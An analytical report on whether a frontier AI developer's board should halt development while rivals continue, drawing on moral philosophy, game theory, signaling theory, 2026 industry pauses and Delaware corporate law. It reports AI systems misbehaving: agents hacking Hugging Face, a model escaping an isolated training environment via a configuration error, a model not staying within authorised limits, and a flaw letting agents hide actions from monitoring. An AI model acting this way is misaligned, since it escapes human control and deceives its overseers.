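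Some laws apply to rivals whatever the board decides. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require or call for frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on those risks. These rules make careless rivals easier to notice but do little to stop them. Karnofsky doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. Several leading companies have signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, but the agreement depends on their own restraint.

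The clearest difference in carefulness is whether developers publish their models' weights. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. But a careful leader cannot prevent such releases by continuing to develop AI. If open models are about four months behind, it can only use those months to help others prepare, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do.

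People also disagree about how much a developer's carefulness matters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they do it "matters enormously". Barnett and Scher think the field has no robust means of controlling AI that far surpasses people. If they are right, a careful company's superintelligence would be almost as dangerous as a careless one's, and it would matter little if a careless company replaced a careful one. Anthropic promises less than Amodei's argument might suggest. For models that could automate AI research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risks but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level".

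### Influence from inside the race

Anthropic's best evidence of its influence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its policy with broadly similar ones within months. It also notes that the principles behind these policies helped to shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such policies. Being a working developer may help because, in Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about which precautions are feasible without holding the industry back, and find it easier to require what companies already do. A company that had stopped could propose a safeguard but could not show that it worked in a competitive product.

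However, the policy that other companies copied publicly committed Anthropic to pausing under certain conditions, so the episode hardly shows that a developer loses influence by being willing to stop. Other developers might have written similar policies without Anthropic's example. Anthropic also admits that some of its hopes failed, since its capability thresholds produced little agreement about the risks and governments acted slowly.

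Safety research is a stronger reason to keep developing. A company that halts can keep studying its existing models, but they will soon be well behind the frontier. Karnofsky points out that some important risks may not appear until AI systems become highly advanced. Unless rivals gave the company's researchers access to those systems, they could not study such risks directly, and their work would gradually become less relevant.

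A lead may also help a company negotiate. Karnofsky compares developers to players in a game, where the leader can most credibly offer a draw. He thinks rivals may be more willing to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win. But this influence has value only if the leader uses it. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation harder than it had by early 2026. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing and for regulators with the power to block both releases and internal training. His call is better evidence than a general claim to influence, but it doesn't show that he influenced policy.

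A board can ask its executives for such evidence before it accepts influence as a reason to continue. They should be able to say which safeguard a rival adopted or which rule a government changed, and why this would not have happened without the company. Anthropic's policy has a similar requirement. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies continuing partly by the danger from other developers' models, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about other developers plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

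### An argument open to every developer

Every developer can use the replacement argument at the same time. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators acted, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If both act on this belief, each continues partly because the other does. Both may be right about what would happen if they stopped alone, and they might still prefer that everyone stopped. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and Williams and Freund agree that it is real.

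The argument therefore cannot show that continuing is safe. If five developers each contribute a fifth of the danger, each can truthfully say that four-fifths of the danger would remain if it stopped, even though the five together cause all of it. Anthropic partly accepts this point, promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the total.

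The argument also does not show that stopping alone achieves nothing. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in a report and said that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less. That is a more modest claim than Kaplan's remark that stopping would not help anyone, and a board would still have to decide whether the smaller benefit justifies stopping.

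A board that accepts the replacement argument also needs to know what would change its mind, or it could use the argument to justify continuing at any level of danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders cannot check what he believes. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. He opposes committing to them because he has very little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance. But his own experience suggests a reason to try, because a board that waits until a valuable model is ready before deciding what would count as too dangerous will face the same pressure he felt to find the model safe.

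## Why might stopping be right while others carry on?

A board that expects its rivals to carry on can still have good reasons to stop. It may believe that its company should not do something so dangerous, whoever else does it. It may also hope that others will follow, or that a delay will let safety research and law catch up. For a board whose mission is an outcome for humanity, the best reasons depend on changing what others do. These reasons support a public halt with stated conditions better than a permanent closure.

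### Responsibility for one's own acts

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case much like the board's. George, a chemist in poor health with a young family, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research more zealously. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* gives an abridged version of the case. Williams used it to criticize utilitarians, who judge an act only by the good and harm that result. They would tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly.

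Bernard Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that utilitarianism leaves no room for this idea. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains his objection to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that we are also responsible for things other people do. If Williams was right, a board could refuse to build a system that might kill people without being responsible for what a rival built instead.

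Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, defended judging acts by their consequences in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). He admitted that this view makes it hard to answer the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", even though a hired killer could say the same. But he thought people accept the excuse too easily.

In one of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their lunch again, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. He treats elections differently, because a single vote changes the result only if it is decisive.

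If every developer adds to the danger, a company that stops removes its share, like a bandit who stays at home. If only the first superintelligence matters, the company's decision is more like a vote. But another bandit could take the absent one's place, so the bandits' example doesn't answer the replacement argument.

Glover's better answer is that refusing has side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do more useful research, and his refusal may lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects may be tiny if the scientist is obscure, but Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. Williams doubted that George would set a precedent, because his decision was not public enough. Rivals and governments would notice if OpenAI stopped, so effects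 that hardly matter in George's case could be a board's main reason to stop.

It is less clear that a board may rely on Williams's own reason, which is integrity. Directors act for others, and OpenAI's mission concerns the outcome for humanity, regardless of who causes any harm. If a halt left humanity worse off, directors who ordered it to preserve their integrity would be putting that integrity ahead of other people's welfare, which is Glover's objection to Williams. A director who cannot in good conscience take part can resign, just as George can refuse the job.

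But a mission defined by an outcome does not justify every means of reaching it. A medical charity could not justify testing lethal drugs on unwilling patients by arguing that a less scrupulous laboratory would do it otherwise. A board could likewise decide that it has no right to impose certain risks on people who never agreed to them, even if other developers would.

OpenAI's leaders seem to accept a limit of this kind. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI declared in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than sacrifice humanity's control over its own future to build it. If OpenAI means this, the limit applies even when a rival is about to build the same thing. Responsibility for one's own acts can therefore justify refusing a particular project, but it is a weaker reason to close the whole company, because most of the company's work may not violate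 the limit.

### If every developer reasons this way

A common reply to "others would do it anyway" is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. If every developer continues because the others will, together they produce the race that each of them objects to. In the table below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The value of x is how good the outcome is for a developer that continues while the other stops.

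| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A continues** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather stop together than race. But if x is 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and B does better by continuing whether or not A stops. B gets 4 instead of 3 if A stops, and 1 instead of 0 if A continues.

If x is 2, B does best by doing whatever A does. If A continues, B should continue, because 1 is better than 0. If A stops, B should stop, because 3 is better than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer continues only because it expects the other to, so if A stops in a way B can see and trust, B has a reason to stop too.

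The value of x depends on how large the prize is and how dangerous each developer thinks its own AI would be. The more a company fears losing control of a superintelligence, the lower it will put x. A board that publishes its evidence of danger may achieve more than one that stops without explanation, because the evidence could lower x for its rivals.

A halt can also make a rival bolder by removing its reason for caution. Suppose x is 4 and racing is so dangerous that each developer gets −1 if both continue. B would then stop if A continued, because 0 is better than −1, but would continue if A stopped. This game is known as chicken.

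These numbers measure what the developers want for themselves. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a mission-bound board should stop if the world is safer with one developer continuing alone than with two racing. The board can judge this only by estimating the risk its rivals pose.

Glover did not think that asking "what if everyone did it?" could replace such estimates. He took up the philosopher David Lyons's objection that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But George would be taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons research than before.

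Versions of the test that ignore what others will do can lead to disaster. Glover's example is a state that disarms because universal disarmament would be good, and is destroyed because no other state disarms. The race that the excuse produces is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement, or to promise to stop if others do, but it isn't enough to justify stopping when they won't. Amodei also thinks voluntary restraint isn't enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling law "the only way to ensure widespread compliance".

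If rivals have already stopped, fairness gives a board another reason to do the same. A developer that carried on would be taking advantage of safety that others had made sacrifices to provide. Glover gave little weight to complaints about free-riding that makes nobody else's task harder, but Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness object to that kind too.

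### A halt as a costly signal

Helen Toner had studied how developers might convince one another of their intentions before she helped dismiss Sam Altman. In October 2023, she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it breaks its word.

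Every developer claims to take safety seriously, and a careless one has as much to gain from the claim as a careful one. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people cannot credibly reveal what only they know if others can see that they have a reason to lie. A sacrifice helps when a sincere person would make it and a pretender would not. Suppose a six-month halt would cost a company $5 billion, while a reputation for caution is worth only $2 billion to it. A company that wanted only the reputation would not halt, so rivals could infer that a company that did halt had some stronger reason.

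CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the sender incurs them. The last column of the table applies them to a developer that wants to show restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test AI models | Promise to pause at a stated level of danger |
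| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Permanently give up computing capacity |
| Instalment costs | Over time, as it keeps the commitment | Continuing verification of AI systems | Lose revenue in each month of a halt |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover them | Investment in more interpretable models | Move staff to safety work that later improves its products |

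A public promise demands little of a company until someone tests it, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause. An open halt is more credible because the company keeps paying for it as long as it lasts. *Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its Claude model as this kind of signal. A wind-down is a sunk cost that nobody could mistake for a publicity stunt, but it uses up the company's bargaining power. A company that has only halted can still offer to extend the halt if its rivals join in.

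*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends asking how easily a company could signal good intent without following through. A halt is easier to fake than it first seems because outsiders cannot see what a company trains internally. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. Yicai reported that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but rivals can't judge how large that disadvantage was without knowing what OpenAI would otherwise have trained. A halt would be much easier to believe if outside assessors could inspect how the company used its computers.

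Others can misread even an expensive and genuine halt. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A government might suspect that a company stopped because of technical trouble, or because it wanted rules that would burden its competitors.

When the heads of several leading AI developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Later that month Trump promised never to stifle the technology. Asked about working with China on AI, he said the United States was leading, so "Why would I want to do anything?" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard,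 *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

A costly halt would be a good answer to the charge of self-interest. A company that calls for a slowdown while racing ahead has the same problem as Glover's scientist who campaigns against weapons research while doing it. But Trump also objects that a slowdown would help China, and a company's sincerity wouldn't answer that. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that companies worried about their models can slow down themselves, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. That leaves a board free to halt, but gives it little reason to expect the government to hold back its rivals.

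Trump's position has softened slightly. Al Bayan's *لا مانع من فرض ضوابط.. ترامب يغيّر نبرته بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that he told the television programme *60 Minutes* he did not mind guardrails on AI, as long as they did not leave the United States behind China. Developers' pauses may have contributed, but so may the hacking incidents or public opinion.

The public may be more receptive to a halt than the government. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall, cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured immediately halting the development of superintelligence. In another poll, 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. These people already believe in the danger, but a halt could show them, and the politicians who want their votes, that a leading company can stop.

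### What a delay can buy

Unless others slow down in response, a company that halts gains time only if it is ahead, and no more time than its lead over the next developer. If the lead is two months, a one-month halt gains one month, but a year-long halt gains only two.

Even two months can be valuable if safety research advances quickly. In Gan's main example, a year of research cuts later danger to about 36% of its original level. At that rate, two months would cut it by about 16%. The company in the first worked example, which had a 30% chance of being first, needed its rivals' risk to fall by 15%, so two months would be just enough. But a company with a clear lead probably has a higher chance of being first. If that chance is 60%, it needs a fall of more than 30%, which would take slightly over four months of research.

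These sums assume that safety researchers can keep making progress without a more capable model to study, and that rivals use what they learn. Anthropic has used its delay partly to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and to isolate the computers it uses to train sensitive models. This work makes Anthropic's models harder to steal but does little to make a rival's next model safer.

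A delay could be worth more once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). As this effect grows, developers will make more progress each month, but people may still need just as long to check a new model.

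Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build later ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A rival that doesn't wait could use that time to catch up, so a single company will struggle to keep up a long wait.

A short halt is unlikely to give Congress time to pass a law. Garekar reported in September that Congress was divided and that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. But a halt could last until developers put in place the oversight they have already scheduled. Under their agreement with Trump, they promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want the independent committee that will oversee those teams to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).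 A developer that waited until February to train its next model could let the auditors and the committee examine its plans first, if everyone kept to the timetable.

### Whether any developer should continue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so they think it hardly matters how careful its developer is. Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that nobody intended. A superintelligence pursuing such goals could take the resources people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

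Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it. One company stopping would not be enough, but in their view it would do no harm, even if it let a less careful rival win. Stopping would be worthwhile if it delayed superintelligence at all or made a ban more likely.

Those who want careful developers to stay at the frontier reply that care lowers the risk even if nobody can guarantee safety. A careful company can study the newest models, influence other developers, and refuse to build some of the models it could build. Altman told CNBC in September that OpenAI's approach "includes sometimes not training a model", Mint reported. A company that has closed can't do any of this. But a careful company's presence does good only if its precautions lower the risk by more than its competing raises it, and only if it stops when a model is too dangerous.

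A board does not have to be certain which side is right. In the first worked example, halting without any effect on rivals raised the risk from 17% to 20%. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and that only a worldwide ban would then prevent catastrophe. If it counts the ban's benefits only in that case, a halt lowers the overall risk only if it raises the chance of a ban by more than 27 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one company. If the board thinks there is a 50% chance that they are right, the threshold falls to 3 points.

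## What has followed when a single developer held back?

When one developer has held back, its rivals have kept launching models, but there is little sign that they sped up in response. Most of the pauses were too short or too limited for a rival to exploit. All the developers that paused meant to keep competing, so their experience is better evidence about temporary halts than about closing a company.

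### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI's research and policy staff managed the delay, and there is no public sign that the board ordered it. They released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

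Other groups caught up during those months. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described a model of the same size, built to write and detect fake news. By August, the chip company Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. Two recent graduates of Brown University had also published their own copy of GPT-2 by then, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had described its method well enough for others to follow. When the company released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

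The delay did persuade at least one person to hold back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint made little difference once the Brown graduates had published their copy, the problem known as the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI lost little by waiting. It withheld one model but continued its research, and in 2020 it produced the far more capable GPT-3.

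Anthropic's delay had a larger commercial cost. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet appointed any directors, so this was management's choice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and the product had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the best public models had narrowed the gap with its own.

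This is the best historical case for the replacement argument, since a competitor took the market Anthropic had left open. But Anthropic's caution had little chance of slowing anyone. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, they knew about the model but not about the decision to hold it back. The delay also didn't ruin Anthropic, which successfully went public in 2026.

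### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI held back on a larger scale after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored some of this work under tighter controls and reviewed the rest case by case. It also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold longer.

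Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. "We need a little longer to do this safely," Altman wrote, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI had also voluntarily shared its plans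 with the White House.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, so rivals could not have slowed down in response while it lasted. Altman wrote that the industry needed to coordinate on shared safety standards, but OpenAI had acted alone, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

While the large run was paused, the company moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the larger runs the company had held back were for future versions of Astra. The company released the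 current version on 3 September, less than four weeks after Altman had asked for more time.

Some of the burden on OpenAI will outlast the pause. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the July attack, according to Fortune (2026).

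OpenAI's leaders did not expect their restraint to stop others from developing these capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI still had a good reason to pause, because a developer can use the time to make its own models safer.

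In the first worked example, suppose a pause lets the company halve its own risk from 10% to 5% while its rivals' risk stays at 20%. Its chance of being first could then fall from 30% to 20% before the overall risk rose above the original 17%. If the pause cut its own risk only to 9%, its chance of being first could fall only to about 27% before the overall risk rose above that level. A company that closes cannot gain in this way, because it has no later model to make safer.

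### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI stopped much more of its work, suspending reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. A research model training in a supposedly isolated environment had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI resumed the suspended work on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

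During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models some connection to the internet, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

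OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume. On 28 September, three days before the restart, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration.

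Outsiders had little chance to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies how to keep AI under control, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

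OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Rivals that relied on its public statements may therefore have believed for three weeks that training was still suspended. Such delays make it harder for developers to coordinate pauses, because each needs to know when the others have resumed.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. This restraint lasted much longer than the pauses in training,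 but it was easier to sustain because OpenAI could still train other models and sell GPT-6 Astra.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic held back some of its own work that summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The suspension did not stop its launches, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

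The table sets the pauses beside some of the rival launches that AFP, Reuters, 9to5Mac and 9to5Google reported.

| What the developer held back | When | Rival launches during or soon after | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks between the July attack and 18 August | xAI's Grok 4.6, 12 August | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Grok 4.6; Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | New safety and security requirements |
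| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Not clear from public reports |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Repairs and a ban on internet access in training |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, and still held back on 18 November | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Not yet ended |

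These launches are weak evidence that rivals were responding to OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, with restricted access at first. Preparing a frontier model takes months, so both companies had almost certainly planned their launches before OpenAI stopped.

Rivals also had little time to gain ground. If the leader in AI typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, an 11-day pause is less than a quarter of that time. A rival that won extra customers during the pause could not have turned their money into researchers and chips before OpenAI resumed. The lack of any visible acceleration is therefore weak evidence against the replacement argument, which is strongest when the company stays out for months or years. Even so, OpenAI has said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

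There is better evidence that several developers became more cautious at about the same time. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to restrict their most capable hacking models to approved users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, two months after OpenAI resumed training.

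OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had enough reason to slow down even if nobody else did, so it would be wrong to attribute all of this to an easing of the race. All three had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Futurum Group describes their decisions on hacking models as independent. To show that one company's halt caused another's, we would need a rival that slowed down without an incident of its own, or executives who said that a competitor's pause had changed their decision.

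Outsiders may soon be better able to confirm a pause. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems, a step Anthropic had also promised. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it might be able to tell whether OpenAI had stopped such a run. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. None of them can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

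### Customers and staff

No published figures show how many customers or employees left because of the 2026 pauses. Customers had little reason to leave, because OpenAI continued to work on its products. The safeguards it introduced afterwards may have annoyed them more. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks. It also warned that software built on the model might have its tasks stopped without a chance to review them first. A developer with looser checks could use this to attract customers long after the pause ended.

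The pauses did not lead to a staff revolt like that of November 2023, although researchers lost time on their most advanced work. Employees had reason to expect the work to resume, and many had something useful to do in the meantime. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its secured systems first, so those researchers could return to work before some of their colleagues. The executives also supported the pauses.

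### Who gave the orders

OpenAI's executives, not its mission-bound board, appear to have ordered the pauses. Altman and Pachocki explained them in public, and neither of the company's two main posts about the August pause mentions the SSC. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This wording does not commit OpenAI to getting the committee's approval for each decision to pause or resume.

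The SSC may still have had some private influence, though OpenAI has not publicly linked the committee's two formal requests for delays to the summer and autumn pauses. Executives who know that a committee can block a release also have a reason to delay it themselves before it does. But if the SSC did press for any of these pauses, outsiders can't tell whether, or how strongly, management resisted.

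Just before the August announcement, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of danger reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. A board that waits for management to recommend a pause depends heavily on people in these roles having enough authority to recommend one.

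The pauses did not satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, one of the two officials who can enforce the Foundation's duties. In November the state sued OpenAI. Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has not yet tested these claims, but the record has an obvious weakness, because OpenAI began its broadest pauses only after its models had got out.

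Everyone who gave these orders meant to start again. A board that closed its company over the executives' objections could not promise staff that their work would resume, or customers that its products would remain available. No frontier developer's board has yet ordered such a closure.

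## Could the board slow the work in secret?

Lawyers and AI researchers have written very little about directors who secretly slow their own company, and there is no known case at a frontier developer. Under company law, directors who deceived their colleagues and investors would lose most of the legal protection they would have if they halted the work openly. Under the risk model, rivals who did not know about the slowdown would have no reason to become more careful.

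### What sabotage by directors would involve

Directors could sabotage the company through ordinary board decisions made for hidden reasons. They could underfund a project, appoint a leader they expected to fail, or use a made-up objection to the price to reject a deal the company needed.

An honest board might make any of these decisions too. Suppose directors refuse to pay for a data centre because they think the company's safety work isn't ready for larger models. If they give that reason, they are governing openly, and the executives can dispute it, offer better safeguards or resign. If they instead say the data centre costs too much, the executives may spend months looking for a cheaper one that the directors will also reject.

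A board can also keep a decision confidential without deceiving anyone. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 listing documents that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model to improve its protection against theft. The delay lasted more than a month, and outsiders seem to have learned of it only from the filing. But nothing suggests that Anthropic gave staff or investors a false reason for it.

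### Good faith

The leading Delaware case on good faith is *In re Walt Disney* (2006). Stockholders sued Disney's directors over a severance package of about $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had been its president for 14 months. The directors won. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors act in bad faith when they actually intend to do harm or consciously disregard their duties, but not when they are merely careless (The Lipton Archive, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails*, 2006). The examples of bad faith that the law firm Potter Anderson (2006) quotes from the case include intentionally acting for a purpose other than "the best interests of the corporation".

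A director who sabotaged OpenAI Group would reply that she had no such purpose. On safety issues she may consider only the mission, so she could argue that serving the mission was in the corporation's best interests. An Anthropic director would have a weaker argument, because she must also weigh stockholders' financial interests, as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) confirms.

The argument would probably fail at OpenAI too. The mission-only rule limits what directors may consider in making a decision, but does not permit them to lie about it afterwards. Courts defer to directors who inform themselves and honestly weigh the options, and the minutes are usually the best evidence that they did. A saboteur can't record her real reasons there without exposing the plan. Potter Anderson's *Disney Affirmed* concludes that directors need not fear liability for bad business decisions if their motives were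 proper, but a director who has disguised her motives will find it much harder to prove they were proper.

She could also have to pay damages herself. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* notes that most large Delaware corporations have adopted a clause like Disney's, which protects directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. But Delaware does not let such a clause cover bad faith or disloyalty.

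### Candour to directors and stockholders

Delaware directors have an "unremitting obligation" to deal candidly with one another, according to *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley*, which it discusses, the Delaware Supreme Court revived claims against the head of the consulting firm Towers Watson. He had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal for his own pay at the combined company.

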